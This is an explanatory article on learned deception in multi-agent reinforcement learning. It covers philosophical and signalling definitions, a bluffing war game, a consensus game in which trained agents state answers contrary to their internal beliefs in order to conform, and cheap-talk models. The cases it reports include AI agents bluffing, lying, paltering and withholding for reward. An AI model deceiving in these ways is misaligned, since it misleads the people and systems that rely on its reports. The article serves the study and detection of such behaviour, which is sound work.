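# Learned deception in multi-agent reinforcement learning, and how to tell it from designed behaviour

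## What counts as a lie by a learning agent

In multi-agent reinforcement learning, several computer agents train at once, each adjusting its behaviour to raise its own reward or a shared one. Learned deception is misleading behaviour that agents pick up during this training because it raises their reward. Researchers have reported it in bargaining agents and, more recently, in simulated social networks of up to 1,000 agents, where some agents gave answers that contradicted their own internal state. Whether an agent in such an experiment lied, made a mistake or followed an arbitrary habit depends partly on definitions, most of which come from philosophy and the study of animal signals, and partly on evidence about what caused the behaviour.

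### Two agents, a hidden fact and one signal

An agent is a program that observes, acts, and receives a numerical reward that depends on what happened. Its policy is the learned rule that turns its observations into an action or message. A neural network usually represents the policy as probabilities, π(a | τ), one for each action a, given the history τ of the agent's own observations and actions. Training shifts these probabilities to increase the expected sum of rewards, often giving later rewards less weight, without anyone telling the agent which action is right.

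Sahbane, Ward and Åslund (2023), in *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception*, use a game small enough to work through by hand. It has two agents, a signaller and a target. The signaller is strong with probability 0.9 and otherwise weak, and only the signaller sees which. It defends or retreats, and the target sees that move before choosing to attack or hold back. The target earns 1 point for attacking a weak signaller or holding back against a strong one, and nothing otherwise. The signaller earns 2 points if the target holds back, plus 1 point for defending when strong or retreating when weak, whether or not it is attacked.

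The target observes only part of the game, so it has to act on the signal. If it attacks whoever retreats, a weak signaller earns 1 point by retreating and 2 by defending. A signaller that always defends averages 2.9 points a game, compared with 2.8 under the honest policy. The target still does best to spare every defender, since nine in ten of them are strong, and neither agent can gain by changing only its own policy. In one game in ten, the target spares an opponent it would have attacked had it known the opponent was weak. When Sahbane and colleagues trained a signaller against a target with this fixed policy, the signaller learned to bluff, although its reward had no term for bluffing.

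In many experiments both sides learn. Under self-play, agents train against one another or against copies of the same policy, so each adapts to partners that are also changing. *Deception in Social Learning* (Chelărescu, 2021), an early statement of the problem of deception in this setting, considers agents that can also alter one another's rewards. In a game called Harvest, agents gather apples that grow back only if enough remain nearby. Chelărescu argued that an agent with an unlimited power to hand out rewards could reward the others for exploring too little and keep most of the apples for itself. The review listed how an agent might detect such deception, or protect itself, among its open questions. Chelărescu argued more from the opportunity to deceive than from observed deception. Experiments with such incentives had mostly shown better cooperation, though some of the researchers who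 ran them had warned of misuse.

### False reports, lies, deception and withholding

Suppose several scouts tell a driver whether a bridge is standing, and the bridge has collapsed. A scout with a faulty sensor reports "standing". This is a false report, a message that does not match the facts, whatever the sender believed.

Another scout's internal state registers the collapse, but it reports "standing" because it is rewarded for agreeing with the other scouts, most of whom say "standing". This scout lies because its message contradicts what its own internal state indicates is true. It need not be trying to mislead anyone, since it would send the same message if the driver were not there to receive it.

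Not every philosopher would call that a lie. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008) gives the traditional definition, under which a liar makes a statement to another person, believes it false, and intends that person to believe it true. Critics of the last condition point to a witness who gives false testimony out of fear of the defendant, without wanting anyone in court to believe it. Most people would say the witness lied. The conforming scout is in much the same position, and for agents like it, a definition that doesn't require an intention to deceive is more useful.

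A lie in this sense can be true. In a Sartre story discussed in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a prisoner tries to mislead his interrogators by saying that a comrade is hiding in the cemetery, but the comrade turns out to be there. An experimenter who compares messages only with the facts will miss such lies and count honest mistakes as lies.

Deception is behaviour that gives another agent a false belief and persists because this benefits the sender, whether or not the words used are true. Suppose a scout earns reward for traffic on its own road. It truthfully tells a driver that the road is clear as far as the bridge, and the driver sets off, wrongly believing that the whole route is open. The scout has not lied, but it has misled the driver with a true statement, which philosophers call paltering. Paltering may be the usual form of machine deception where agents can use language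 freely. *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (Starace, Baumgaertner and Soule, 2026) reports that, in a role-playing game with a character built to deceive, 95.8% of the deception worked by misdirection and the rest by fabrication, so checking the character's statements for falsehood would have caught very little of it.

Finally, a scout may know that the bridge has collapsed and say nothing. This is withholding, which means staying silent instead of reporting what one believes. Silence is a lie only if the parties have agreed that it means something, but it can still deceive, for instance if the driver takes it to mean that all is well and the scout profits. *Deceptive Reinforcement Learning for Privacy-Preserving Planning* (2021) presents the account of the military theorists Bell and Whaley, who divided all deception into "showing the false" and "hiding the true". A scout that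 is silent because it doesn't know about the collapse withholds nothing, so counting silences doesn't measure withholding unless we also know what the silent agents believed.

### What the formal definitions require

Many experimenters do not define deception. Starace and colleagues report that 39% of 18 papers on deceptive algorithms in games gave no formal definition. Two accounts are precise enough to apply to a learning agent, but they disagree about some of the most important cases.

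Ward and co-authors proposed one of them in *Honesty Is the Best Policy* (2023), using causal games, which are diagrams of who observes what, who decides what and what each party earns. As Sahbane and colleagues restate it, an agent S deceives an agent T about a proposition φ if

1. S intentionally causes T's decision;
2. T believes φ, and φ is false;
3. S does not believe φ.

"Believes" and "intends" have behavioural meanings here. An agent believes φ if it acts as though it had observed that φ is true and would have acted differently had it observed that φ is false. It intends an outcome if that outcome is its reason for choosing one policy over another, meaning that it would have been content with the other policy had the outcome been certain anyway.

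The bluffing signaller meets all three conditions. When it is weak and defends, the target holds back, as it would on seeing a strong opponent. The target would have attacked on seeing a weak one, so it falsely believes the signaller is strong. We can test for intention by fixing the target's decision at "no attack" whatever the signaller does. Honesty then earns 3 points in every game and constant defence only 2.9. The signaller would therefore switch to honesty, which means its bluff was worth making only for its effect on the target.

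A signaller that always defends does not respond to its own type, so by the behavioural test it believes neither that it is strong nor that it is weak, although it has directly observed that it is weak. This satisfies the third condition of Ward's definition, which requires only that the deceiver lack the belief that it is strong. It does not establish a lie, because a lie requires a belief that the message contradicts. When an agent sends the same message whatever it has observed, researchers cannot identify such a belief from its behaviour and have to look for it in the network's internal state.

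The definition therefore requires experiments, but not a theory of machine minds. A trained network with fixed weights computes outputs from inputs and does not choose its policy anew, so "would have chosen otherwise" has to mean that training would have produced a different policy had the target responded differently. The direct way to test this is to fix the target's response and train again. Sahbane and colleagues could check every possible setting in their tiny games, but they warn that this may become intractable in larger ones.

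*Alignment of Language Agents* (Kenton, Everitt and colleagues, 2021) defines deception without reference to the sender's intentions or beliefs, adapting a definition that the biologists Searcy and Nowicki wrote for animal signals. A signal is deceptive if a receiver registers something, Y, from the signaller; if the receiver then responds in a way that benefits the signaller and would be appropriate if Y meant X; and if X is not the case. A false signal that does not benefit the sender is therefore an error, not a deception. Kenton and colleagues added that Y may be the absence of a signal, since people expect an AI system to cooperate with them and silence can betray that expectation. Biologists have to infer benefit from evolutionary fitness, which is hard to measure, but researchers studying a trained agent can measure it from the reward.

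The bluff counts as deception on this account too, and showing this requires only the facts, the payoffs and the target's response. This is part of the account's appeal when it is unclear whether an agent can be said to have intentions. *When Do Large Language Models Exhibit Unsolicited Deception?* (2025) adopts a functional definition because researchers have not settled whether it is useful to ascribe intentions to language models, and the doubt is at least as strong for a network with a few thousand weights.

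The signalling account is too broad. Researchers of animal behaviour recognise a passive level of deception, which the animal cannot stop. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) gives mimicry and camouflage as examples. Under the signalling account, a box wired to always display "defend" would also deceive attackers whenever its owner was weak and gained by being spared. The box would fail Ward's test, because it would not have adapted if attackers had responded differently. Requiring that the benefit explain why the behaviour persists would also exclude the box, without making intention a requirement again.

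*AI Deception* (Chen, Fang and colleagues, 2025) gives a more recent version of the signalling account and adds three signs that distinguish a strategy from a lucky error. The signal becomes more likely as its reward increases, it recurs in similar situations, and controlled interventions show that it changes what the receiver believes and does. All three are practical to check in a simulator. In this version, the receiver's belief no longer has to be false, but it must differ from the signaller's, so an experimenter who adopts it has to find out what the signaller believed.

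The two accounts treat the conforming scout differently. If it would repeat "standing" whatever effect its words had, it does not intend to influence anyone and so does not deceive in Ward's sense. On the signalling account, its message is deceptive if it helps to keep the other scouts saying "standing" and the conforming scout is rewarded when they agree, because it then benefits from their error, even though it only copied them. So two careful readers can accept the finding that agents lied to fit in and still disagree about whether those agents deceived.

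### From designed to emergent

The more of a deceptive behaviour the designer supplied, the less it reveals about learning. At one extreme, the reward includes a term that rewards the agent when another agent holds a false belief. Chen and colleagues treat such deceptive reinforcement learning separately from cases where deception arises from flawed training incentives. This is reasonable because if the agent then deceives, the training has worked as intended.

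An agent that is assigned a role has more to work out for itself. In *Deception and Communication in Autonomous Multi-Agent Systems*, Milkowski and Weninger (2026) ran 1,100 games of Among Us with a language model playing every part. Impostors in the game win by killing crewmates without being found out. The paper describes the deception as arising "from goal-driven interaction rather than from explicit instruction". But the rules give an impostor little reason to be candid, so the goal of concealment came with the role. The models did choose how to conceal, and they mostly hedged and seldom told outright falsehoods.

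A prompt can call for dishonesty more directly. In *Lessons from a Chimp*, Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025) discuss an experiment in which a model was instructed to answer wrongly wherever a correct answer might reveal dangerous information. The model did so, which they point out is consistent with the unremarkable hypothesis that models tend to follow instructions. All these cases are designed deception, in which a reward term, rule, role or prompt calls for the behaviour.

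Emergent dishonesty is lying or deception that the designers did not ask for, although they wrote the incentives. Agents typically learn it because it increases their reward, even though the reward function does not explicitly refer to it. The war game is a toy example. Kenton and colleagues cite a negotiating agent, built by Lewis and others in 2017, that learned to deceive through self-play though no one had designed it to. In the consensus game in *Modelling Opinion Dynamics at Scale with Deep MARL* (Seier, Kaplowitz and colleagues, 2026), agents are rewarded for being right and for matching their neighbours, and some come to state the opposite of what a readout of their internal state indicates is true.

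Calling a message a lie is a claim about what caused it, so transcripts of false messages cannot establish that an agent lied. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (Shkolnikov, 2026) illustrates this with a machine that tosses two coins. One toss decides whether it announces that it will trade on insider information, and the other decides whether it announces that it will admit this to the user. A quarter of the time, the machine announces that it will trade and will not admit it, which looks like a plan to deceive even though neither toss influences the other. Many policies also choose their messages partly by chance. A policy that sends the truthful message with probability 0.9 will still send something else a tenth of the time, so the probabilities are better evidence than any single message.

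Even an agent that really prefers misleading messages may not have developed the strategy itself. A person who reads out a misleading script deceives the listener, but the strategy is the scriptwriter's. Shkolnikov uses the term "emergence misattribution" for treating deceptive behaviour in a new setting as proof that a model developed the strategy independently. The objection is strongest for language models, because their training text is full of human deceit. A small network that starts from random weights and learns only from reward has not been trained on such text, so it is a better subject for studying whether deception can develop independently. Its apparently deceptive messages could still have other explanations, including poor training, a mistaken belief, or a convention, which is an arbitrary shared habit that gives a different meaning to a message that looks false.

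Choosing among these explanations requires a control condition. Summerfield and colleagues object to studies that use perfect behaviour as the baseline, since chance alone will produce departures from it. A better comparison is between agents that gain reward from the false message and otherwise identical agents that do not. In the war game, this would mean removing the 2 points for escaping attack and training the signaller again. The signaller would then earn 1 point a game by being honest and 0.9 by always defending. If weak signallers still defend after enough training, they cannot be doing so to avoid attack.

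## A consensus game in which agents lie to match their neighbours

The consensus game makes this kind of comparison easy because a single number sets how much of an agent's reward comes from being right and how much from matching its neighbours. Seier and colleagues at the University of Oxford trained separate populations at different values of that number.

### The rules and the networks

At the start of an episode, the simulator picks a hidden truth, 0 or 1, with equal probability. Some agents then receive a private signal drawn from a normal distribution centred on the truth with a standard deviation of 1.7. The others receive 0.5, which gives no information about the truth. At each of the episode's 20 steps, an agent sees its neighbours' previous answers and then answers 0, answers 1 or stays silent. No agent finds out the truth during the episode.

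A single signal lies closer to the true value than to the false one only about 62% of the time, so agents have good reason to take one another into account.

The reward at each step is

reward = α × accuracy + (1 − α) × conformity.

Accuracy is +0.1 for a right answer, −0.2 for a wrong one and 0 for silence. Conformity compares the agent's answer with each neighbour's answer at the same step, gives +0.1 for a match and −0.2 for a mismatch, and averages the results over the neighbours. It is also 0 if the agent stays silent. The reward weighting α is the share given to accuracy, so the reward depends only on accuracy at α = 1 and only on conformity at α = 0. Because the penalty for a wrong answer is twice the reward for a right one, an agent at α = 1 can expect to gain from answering only if it is more than two-thirds sure.

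All the agents in a population run the same neural network. It takes an agent's identity number as an input, so agents can learn different behaviours, and it learns how much attention each agent should give each neighbour. Seier and colleagues randomly swapped the labels 0 and 1 for each agent, a method called other-play, to stop the population from settling on an answer in advance. They also trained a belief head, an extra output that estimates the truth from an agent's internal state, and counted an agent as lying when its answer was the opposite of that estimate.

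They ran the game on three networks built from records of real interactions:

| Network | Agents | Ties | Agents with a private signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bluesky | 1,000 | 14,559, fixed | 14% |
| US Congress on X | 475 | 13,289, fixed | 8% |
| Hadza | 37 | about 44 at a time, changing | 100% |

The Bluesky network links users in the site's machine-learning community who liked one another's posts. The Congress network links members who reposted, mentioned or replied to one another in early 2022, and it splits mostly along party lines. The Hadza network uses GPS records to link Hadza hunter-gatherers in northern Tanzania who came within two metres of each other.

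An agent on Bluesky or in Congress has many more neighbours than a Hadza agent. Seier and colleagues compensated by giving signals to fewer agents, so that in every network an average agent and its neighbours start with about two signals between them. In total there are roughly 140 signals on Bluesky, 38 in Congress and 37 among the Hadza. An observer who pooled all the signals in a network would identify the truth in 96–97% of episodes in Congress and among the Hadza, and almost always on Bluesky. Each population therefore has enough evidence to do well, provided its agents pass it on.

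### When lying pays

Seier and colleagues explain that an agent may lie when its confidence in the truth exceeds the accuracy of the population. Their reward formula gives a more exact condition. The calculation below is not theirs, and it covers only a single step.

Suppose an agent believes its own answer with probability p. It expects a share q of its neighbours to give the opposite answer and a share h to give its own. If it answers honestly, it can expect to earn

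0.3 × [αp + (1 − α)h] − 0.2,

and if it lies,

0.3 × [α(1 − p) + (1 − α)q] − 0.2.

Silence earns 0. Lying therefore beats honesty when

(1 − α)(q − h) > α(2p − 1).

The left side reflects the agreement an agent gains by switching to the other answer, and the right side reflects the accuracy it expects to lose. The better answer must also be better than staying silent, which is true only if the expression in that answer's square brackets exceeds two-thirds.

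Take an agent that is 90% sure of its answer, with 90% of its neighbours saying the opposite and 10% agreeing with it:

| α | Honest answer | Lie | Silence | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | −0.122 | 0.022 | 0 | Lie |
| 0.5 | −0.050 | −0.050 | 0 | Silence |
| 0.8 | 0.022 | −0.122 | 0 | Honest answer |

This agent does best to lie when α is below about 0.29, to withhold its belief when α is between about 0.29 and 0.71, and to be honest when α is above about 0.71. If an experimenter raised α from 0.2 to 0.5, the agent would stop lying, but it would withhold its belief rather than report it truthfully.

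An agent can have this incentive even when it is certain of its own answer. If all of its neighbours give an answer it knows to be false, repeating that answer yields a reward of 0.1(1 − α) − 0.2α, which is positive whenever α is below one-third. When α is above 0.5, lying can be the best choice only for an agent that is less than two-thirds sure of its own answer. If agents maximised only the current step's reward, we would expect confident agents to lie at low α and very few agents to lie above 0.5.

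As the formula is written, an agent that speaks loses 0.2 for each silent neighbour, just as it does for each one that disagrees. This loss is the same whether the agent lies or tells the truth, so it doesn't affect that choice, but it makes silence more attractive. If 70% of the neighbours opposed the agent in the example, 10% agreed and 20% were silent, lying would earn −0.026 at α = 0.2. Lying would still earn more than honesty, but the agent would do better to say nothing.

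Trained agents also take later steps into account, since a reward at the end of an episode counts for more than 80% of one at the start. This can make honest dissent worthwhile. An agent at α = 0.2 that is certain all its neighbours are wrong earns 0.04 a step by agreeing with them and −0.14 by contradicting them, so one step of dissent lowers its reward by 0.18. If its dissent won the neighbours over, it would earn 0.1 a step instead of 0.04, and it would need more than three such steps to make up the loss. An agent with a strong influence on its few neighbours might manage that, but one agent among dozens probably could not, which is one reason to expect more lying in dense networks.

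Looking ahead can also lead an agent to speak when it knows nothing, because early guesses help the group agree sooner. If everyone guesses at random, a guess earns −0.05 on average, which is worse than silence. But once the neighbours have settled on an answer, an agent at α = 0.2 earns 0.07 a step on average by repeating it, even if the group reached that answer by chance.

### What the trained agents did

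As expected, Seier and colleagues found very few liars above α = 0.5 and more as conformity came to dominate the reward. A larger share of agents lied on the Bluesky and Congress networks than on the Hadza network.

This dependence on α is the main evidence that the agents' lies are a response to the reward for agreement. The agents had the same kind of network and signals throughout, and they could have given false answers at any setting. Lying is unsurprising at low α, where the designers had made it the answer with the highest reward for any agent surrounded by neighbours who disagreed with it. The dishonesty is still emergent, because the designers did not ask for lies and no part of the reward refers to the belief head. The simulation also shows how often agents end up in that position, which can't be calculated from the reward alone because it depends on the network and on what the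 other agents have learned.

An agent that answers 0 counts as a liar whether its belief head leans only slightly towards 1 or is nearly certain of it. Private signals alone seldom justify much confidence. If the truth is 1, a signal one standard deviation above it supports a confidence of only 68%, and an agent would need a signal of almost 7 to be 90% sure. Agents this confident must usually have learned a good deal from their neighbours' earlier answers. Still, the liars that had private signals tended to have ones that pointed strongly against the majority, so lying was not confined to agents with no evidence either way.

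Seier and colleagues illustrate the behaviour at α = 0.2 with three episodes chosen for their interesting outcomes, so the episodes may not be typical. In the Congress episode, the population split into two camps. Most of the agents in one cluster lied, giving the wrong answer even though their belief heads had identified the truth. Any one of them would probably have lost reward by being the first to answer truthfully.

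In the Bluesky episode, the population settled on the right answer even though many agents were lying. Presumably most of these liars believed the wrong answer and gave the right one to fit in. In the Hadza episode, the population settled on the wrong answer without any agent lying. An experimenter who checked the answers only against the facts would have misjudged the honesty of both populations.

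Strong conformity also made the large populations less accurate. Accuracy dropped sharply when α fell to around 0.3 on Bluesky and 0.45 in Congress. Below those values, both populations were less accurate than the Hadza one, although Bluesky had about four times as many private signals.

Seier and colleagues suggest that the useful signals were lost in noise. Most agents on the two social media networks have no private signal. When α is high, they tend to wait for others to speak, but when it is below about 0.5, more of them guess at the first step to reach agreement early. Their neighbours then see a few informed answers among many random ones. A test with different penalties supports this explanation. When Seier and colleagues made guessing less risky by cutting the penalty for a wrong or mismatched answer from 0.2 to 0.1 or 0.05, accuracy fell on the two large networks but rose on the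 Hadza network, where every agent has some evidence to share.

Seier and colleagues list group size among the causes of poor accuracy, but their controlled comparisons are more mixed. A synthetic network of 1,000 agents, with Hadza-like changing ties and a signal for everyone, was almost always right by the end and did better than the real 37-agent Hadza network. A 37-agent Bluesky network did worse than the Hadza network at every α, even though all of its agents had signals. When the Bluesky network grew from 37 agents to 1,000, accuracy improved above α = 0.3 and fell slightly at α = 0.1. The structure of the ties and the scarcity of signals therefore seem to matter more than the number of agents. Changing ties probably help because they expose each agent to more independent sources, so a few central agents have less power to spread an error. These comparisons measured accuracy, not lying,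 so it is unclear which difference between the networks produced the extra liars.

### Why some conformity helps the Hadza network

On the Hadza network, populations with some conformity reward had more correct answers in the middle of an episode than purely truth-seeking ones. The advantage was greater when agents met less often.

The penalty for mistakes explains this. A truth-seeking agent that is 60% sure expects to lose reward by answering, so it waits. With few meetings, it may wait a long time before it is more than two-thirds sure. A conformity reward lets the same agent also earn something by matching a neighbour, so more agents answer. Because most of them have at least a little evidence, many of the additional answers are right.

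Seier and colleagues found that conformity no longer improved accuracy at the middle steps when they counted only the agents that had answered. As an invented example, suppose that 20 of the 37 truth-seeking agents have answered by step 8, and 18 of them are right. In a more conforming population, 34 have answered and 24 are right. The conforming population has more correct answers, but only 71% of its answers are right, compared with 90% in the other. Seier and colleagues note that leaving out silent agents may suit a vote, in which abstentions don't count, but they prefer to include them because they want agents both to answer and to be right. Conformity made uncertain agents more willing to answer, but the results do not show that it made them better informed.

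Conformity might help in another way if agents change their beliefs as well as their answers. *Conformity in Scientific Networks* (2018) describes a model by Zollman in which agents first state opinions based on their own evidence and then adopt whichever belief most of their neighbours hold. This often makes them more likely to reach the correct belief, because a majority combines several people's evidence. The benefit depends on agents stating their first opinions sincerely. In the consensus game, conforming agents may have started guessing before anyone had evidence to share.

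### What earlier models left out

Most models of opinion give agents a fixed rule, such as averaging their neighbours' views. Seier and colleagues let agents learn their own rules and tested them on a network of 100 agents in five clusters. By the end, an average of 98% of the trained truth-seeking agents were right, compared with 89% and 87% under two hand-written rules based on Bayesian reasoning. The trained agents ended up polarised in 1% of episodes, compared with 37% and 31% under the same two rules. On another network, agents rewarded only for agreement came close to full agreement by the third step because they had learned to follow the most central agent. An averaging rule that let agents wait took ten steps.

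The consensus game developed from a smaller one. In *Fake News in Social Networks*, Aymanns, Foerster and Georg (2017) trained ten agents to endorse or oppose a claim over 20 steps, using private signals and their neighbours' past actions. Because these agents could not stay silent and were rewarded only for accuracy, Aymanns and colleagues could treat an agent's action as a sign of what it believed. That inference is no longer safe when agents are also rewarded for agreeing with their neighbours.

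False consensus in the earlier game came from an outside adversary who distorted one agent's private signal. In one episode, seven of the ten agents began with the right answer and all ten ended with the wrong one. On a star network, where every other agent is linked to one central agent, attacks lowered average accuracy by 10% to 40%, depending on which agent the adversary chose, and attacks on the central agent lowered it most. Agents that had trained with an adversary present were harder to mislead. The agents had no reason to lie, so they presumably gave the wrong answer because they had come to believe it. To an outsider, they would look much like the agents in the Congress cluster, which gave the wrong answer despite having identified the right one. Better evidence might correct the misled agents, but most agents in the Congress cluster already had the evidence they needed.

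Gaisbauer, Olbrich and Banisch (2019), in *The dynamics of opinion expression*, studied agents that can withhold their opinions but cannot lie about them. Each agent belongs to one of two groups with fixed, opposed opinions, and it learns only whether to speak. Speaking always deducts a small amount, c, from the agent's reward. The agent also gains 1 point if a randomly chosen neighbour voices agreement, loses 1 if the neighbour voices disagreement, and gets nothing if the neighbour is silent. It keeps a running average of its rewards for speaking and is more likely to speak when that average is higher.

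This reproduces what the political scientist Elisabeth Noelle-Neumann called the spiral of silence. People who think they are in the minority stop speaking, which makes their side look even smaller and silences more of them. In the model, the outcome depends on γ, the ratio of the strength of a group's internal ties to that of its ties with the other group. A group can keep speaking while the other is silent if its γ exceeds c/(1 − c), but both can keep speaking only if each has a γ above (1 + c)/(1 − c). When c is 0.1, these thresholds are about 0.11 and 1.22. Two groups with γ = 1 therefore cannot both keep speaking, and either could end up dominating. A well-connected minority can also dominate, unless it is so small that even the strongest internal ties leave it below the lower threshold.

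Equilibrium analysis cannot determine which of the two groups will prevail. *Modeling Public Opinion Dynamics* (2025), which studies the same model on clustered networks, gives this as a reason to study learning instead, which leads a population from a particular starting point to a particular outcome.

In Gaisbauer and colleagues' model, agents voice only sincere opinions, but those who speak may not represent the whole population. In the consensus game, the speakers may be both unrepresentative and insincere, so anyone estimating what the population believes would have to correct for both problems.

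The polarised Congress episode ran for 20 steps, far too few to show that the split would last. In another learning model, introduced by Banisch and Olbrich, agents are rewarded for expressing opinions that their neighbours share. *How Social Reinforcement Learning Can Lead to Metastable Polarisation* (Meylahn and Meylahn, 2024) proves that any connected network in this model eventually reaches consensus, although Banisch and Olbrich's simulations had appeared to settle into lasting polarisation. Consensus can take a very long time. In one of Meylahn and Meylahn's simulations, the agents stayed divided for more than 5.8 million steps and then quickly converged. The proof does not cover the consensus game, which has different rules.

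### What a consensus reveals

If agents gain by agreeing, their agreement is weaker evidence that they are right. *Truth and Conformity on Networks* (Mohseni and Williams, 2019) works out how much weaker in a model whose payoffs closely resemble those of the consensus game. Each agent must declare one of two answers. It receives α times the probability it assigns to its declared answer being true, plus 1 − α times the share of its neighbours who have declared the same answer. When no neighbours are silent, the condition for lying is the one derived above, (1 − α)(q − h) > α(2p − 1).

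Mohseni and Williams's agents update their beliefs by Bayes' rule rather than learning by trial and error. They know that others may be conforming, but not how strongly. If an agent repeats what all its neighbours say, observers can rule out only that it both cares a great deal about the truth and firmly believes the opposite. If it contradicts all of them, observers learn that it probably has strong evidence and cares about being right. Dissent is therefore the most informative declaration, but it is rare. On average, observers learn most from an agent whose neighbours are evenly divided, because the pressures from the two sides cancel and the agent says what it believes.

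The payoffs of the consensus game show the same result more clearly. Suppose that all of an agent's neighbours answer 1, and consider a single step. At α = 0.2, the agent does best to answer 1 whatever it believes, so its answer is no evidence of the truth. At α = 0.8, it should answer 1 only if it gives that answer a probability above 58%, answer 0 only if that probability is below 17%, and otherwise say nothing. Agreement at α = 0.8 is therefore evidence that the agents believe their answers, and silence suggests that an agent's probability lies between the two thresholds. Because the same consensus can justify very different conclusions, anyone interpreting the answers needs to know the rewards.

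Mohseni and Williams also proved that their agents eventually come to believe and declare the truth, however strong the pressure to conform is for most of them. The proof requires a continuing supply of evidence that can be arbitrarily strong, and a chance that some agents care almost entirely about the truth. *Conformity in Scientific Networks* reports that this long-run result does not hold under other reasonable modelling choices. Even if the result were general, it would give little reason to expect agents in the consensus game to become truthful, because they receive at most one private signal, an episode ends after 20 steps, and everyone has the same α.

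Gradwohl, Hillman and Spruk (2026) found in *Moral Inversion* that a larger reward for insincerity usually, but not always, makes a consensus less reliable. In their model, people speak once each, in sequence, after seeing some private evidence and everyone's earlier statements. They earn 1 point for endorsing the true account of an event, plus a payoff v for endorsing one particular account, L, whether or not it is true. Everyone knows about this payoff and allows for it.

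Raising v leads more people to endorse L, which makes a false consensus on L more likely. But it also makes each endorsement weaker evidence for L, so later speakers are slower to follow it. The first effect is larger if strong private evidence is rarer than weak evidence. In one example, the two accounts start out equally likely and no piece of evidence favours either by more than three to one. Raising v from 0 to 1/4 then doubles the chance of a consensus on L when L is false, from 25% to 50%. The chance that a consensus on L is correct falls from 75% to 64%.

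In the counterexample, each person receives a test result that is 90% accurate with probability 5/7 and 75% accurate otherwise. When v is 3/7, the first person endorses L only if the test favours L. If they do, everyone after them endorses L too, whatever their own tests show. When v is 7/13, the first person endorses L even if a 75% accurate test points the other way. Later speakers know this, so they keep using their own results. A consensus on L therefore takes more evidence and is less often false. The exception is limited, because raising v to 3/4 makes a false consensus more likely than at 3/7.

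These numbers do not transfer to the consensus game, where the additional reward is for matching the neighbours' answers rather than for giving one fixed answer. The underlying point probably does transfer, because agents trained together under a strong conformity reward have ample opportunity to learn that their neighbours' answers carry little information. They may therefore reach a false consensus without anyone being fooled, as can happen in Gradwohl and colleagues' model, where everyone interprets the public statements correctly.

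### From trained agents to people

Seier and colleagues repeated their training with ten random seeds, which set the starting weights and the other chance events in a run. With one seed, agents collapsed into silence at several values of α, so the results come from the other nine. It makes sense to exclude a silent population when measuring what agents say, but the collapse shows that agents can also respond to these rewards by going silent. When the penalties were large enough, every population stayed silent indefinitely, so the amount of lying depends on the penalty for a mistake as well as on α.

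The agents had also not reached an equilibrium, in which no agent could do better by changing only its own policy. Seier and colleagues tested this by freezing a trained population and retraining one randomly chosen agent from scratch. They did this for three agents, whose average reward rose by up to 20% at high values of α, where there are few liars. The test therefore does little to undermine the finding that agents lie at low α, but it does show that a trained agent's behaviour may not be the best available to it. To show that a particular liar had nothing to gain from honesty, one would have to retrain that liar.

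The comparison with people is weaker. Seier and colleagues compared the weight that each simulated agent learned to place on its neighbours with how often real Bluesky users liked one another's posts. The best match came from populations at α = 0.2, where fitting in counts four times as much as being right. The data contain no measure of what the users privately believed, so they cannot show whether anyone lied or whether real users share that weighting. Some simple formulas, which involve no training for conformity, matched the data about as well, including one that assigns weight according to how many contacts two users share. None of the trained populations matched the Congress data well, perhaps because politicians also care about influence and reputation, which the reward leaves out.

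Seier and colleagues suggest that human conformity may have evolved in small groups, where it helps, and that it now does harm on social media. Their results are compatible with this, but the three networks differ in size, structure and share of informed agents, so many other explanations would also fit. The model also leaves out recommendation algorithms, limits on attention and differences in agents' preferences. The Hadza data record only who came within two metres of whom, not what anyone believed or said.

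## Games in which conflicting interests or assigned roles reward deception

The lying agents in the consensus game earned their reward by matching their neighbours, whether or not anyone believed them. In many other games, an agent gains only if a listener acts on its message, and the two have different goals. Some designers only set those goals. Others also pair the sender with listeners that cannot adapt, give it a built-in model of how the listener reasons, or assign it a role it must conceal to win. In the most extreme cases, designers reward the sender directly for giving others false beliefs.

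### Different goals and free messages

Economists call a message cheap talk if it costs nothing to send and binds nobody. Sobel and Crawford (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, analysed what a well-informed sender will tell a receiver whose goals differ somewhat from its own. The sender sees a state θ, and the receiver sees only the sender's message before choosing an action a. Wolitzky (2024), in *Lecture 4*, a set of MIT course notes, works through a simple case in which θ is equally likely to be any number between 0 and 1, and the payoffs are

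receiver: −(a − θ)²

sender: −(a − θ − b)².

The receiver's payoff is highest when its action equals the state. The sender's is highest when that action exceeds the state by b, the sender's bias. Neither payoff depends on the message itself, so the designers have neither rewarded nor punished lying.

If the sender had a bias of 0.1 and the receiver believed every report, the sender would add 0.1 to the true state and get exactly the action it wanted. A receiver that knew this would subtract 0.1 from each report, the sender would then add 0.2, and so on, so exact reporting cannot last.

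Vaguer ones can. Suppose the sender says "low" when the state is below some threshold t and "high" when it is above. The receiver does best to choose the middle of the range it has heard about, which is t/2 after "low" and (1 + t)/2 after "high". A sender that sees a state of exactly t must be indifferent between the two messages, so its ideal action, t + b, has to lie halfway between the receiver's two responses:

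t + b = (1 + 2t)/4, and therefore t = 1/2 − 2b.

With a bias of 0.1, the sender says "low" for states below 0.3 and "high" for states above it, and the receiver chooses 0.15 after "low" and 0.65 after "high". A sender that sees 0.25 wants an action of 0.35, which is closer to 0.15 than to 0.65, so it has no reason to say "high".

A third informative message is impossible at this bias. The indifference condition makes each range longer than the one below it by 4b, or 0.4. Three ranges would have lengths of x, x + 0.4 and x + 0.8, which add up to more than 1 even if x is zero. At a bias of 1/4 or more, the only equilibrium is babbling, in which the messages carry no information and the receiver ignores them. Babbling is also an equilibrium at every lower bias, so agents that send meaningless messages may have settled into it. Many of those messages would look false but would not mislead the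 receiver.

The receiver is not fooled in the two-message equilibrium either. It correctly takes "high" to mean "above 0.3" and chooses 0.65, which is too high for some of those states and too low for others, but right on average. Its average squared error is 0.031, compared with 0.083 if it had no information. Crawford and Sobel proved that, under much more general assumptions, the sender in equilibrium still reports, in effect, only the range in which the state lies. The sender's incentive to exaggerate also hurts the sender. Its average loss is 0.041, but would be only 0.010 if it could commit to reporting the exact state.

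A receiver that responds optimally to the sender's strategy does at least as well on average as one that ignores the messages, because ignoring them is always an option. Experimenters can therefore test whether a trained receiver gets less reward than it would by ignoring the sender. If it does, either the sender has misled it or the receiver has learned badly. This test misses some deception. In the war game described earlier, the target spares weak opponents that bluff, but the bluffs leave it no worse off than ignoring the signals would, because nine opponents in ten are strong and without a signal it would have spared them all.

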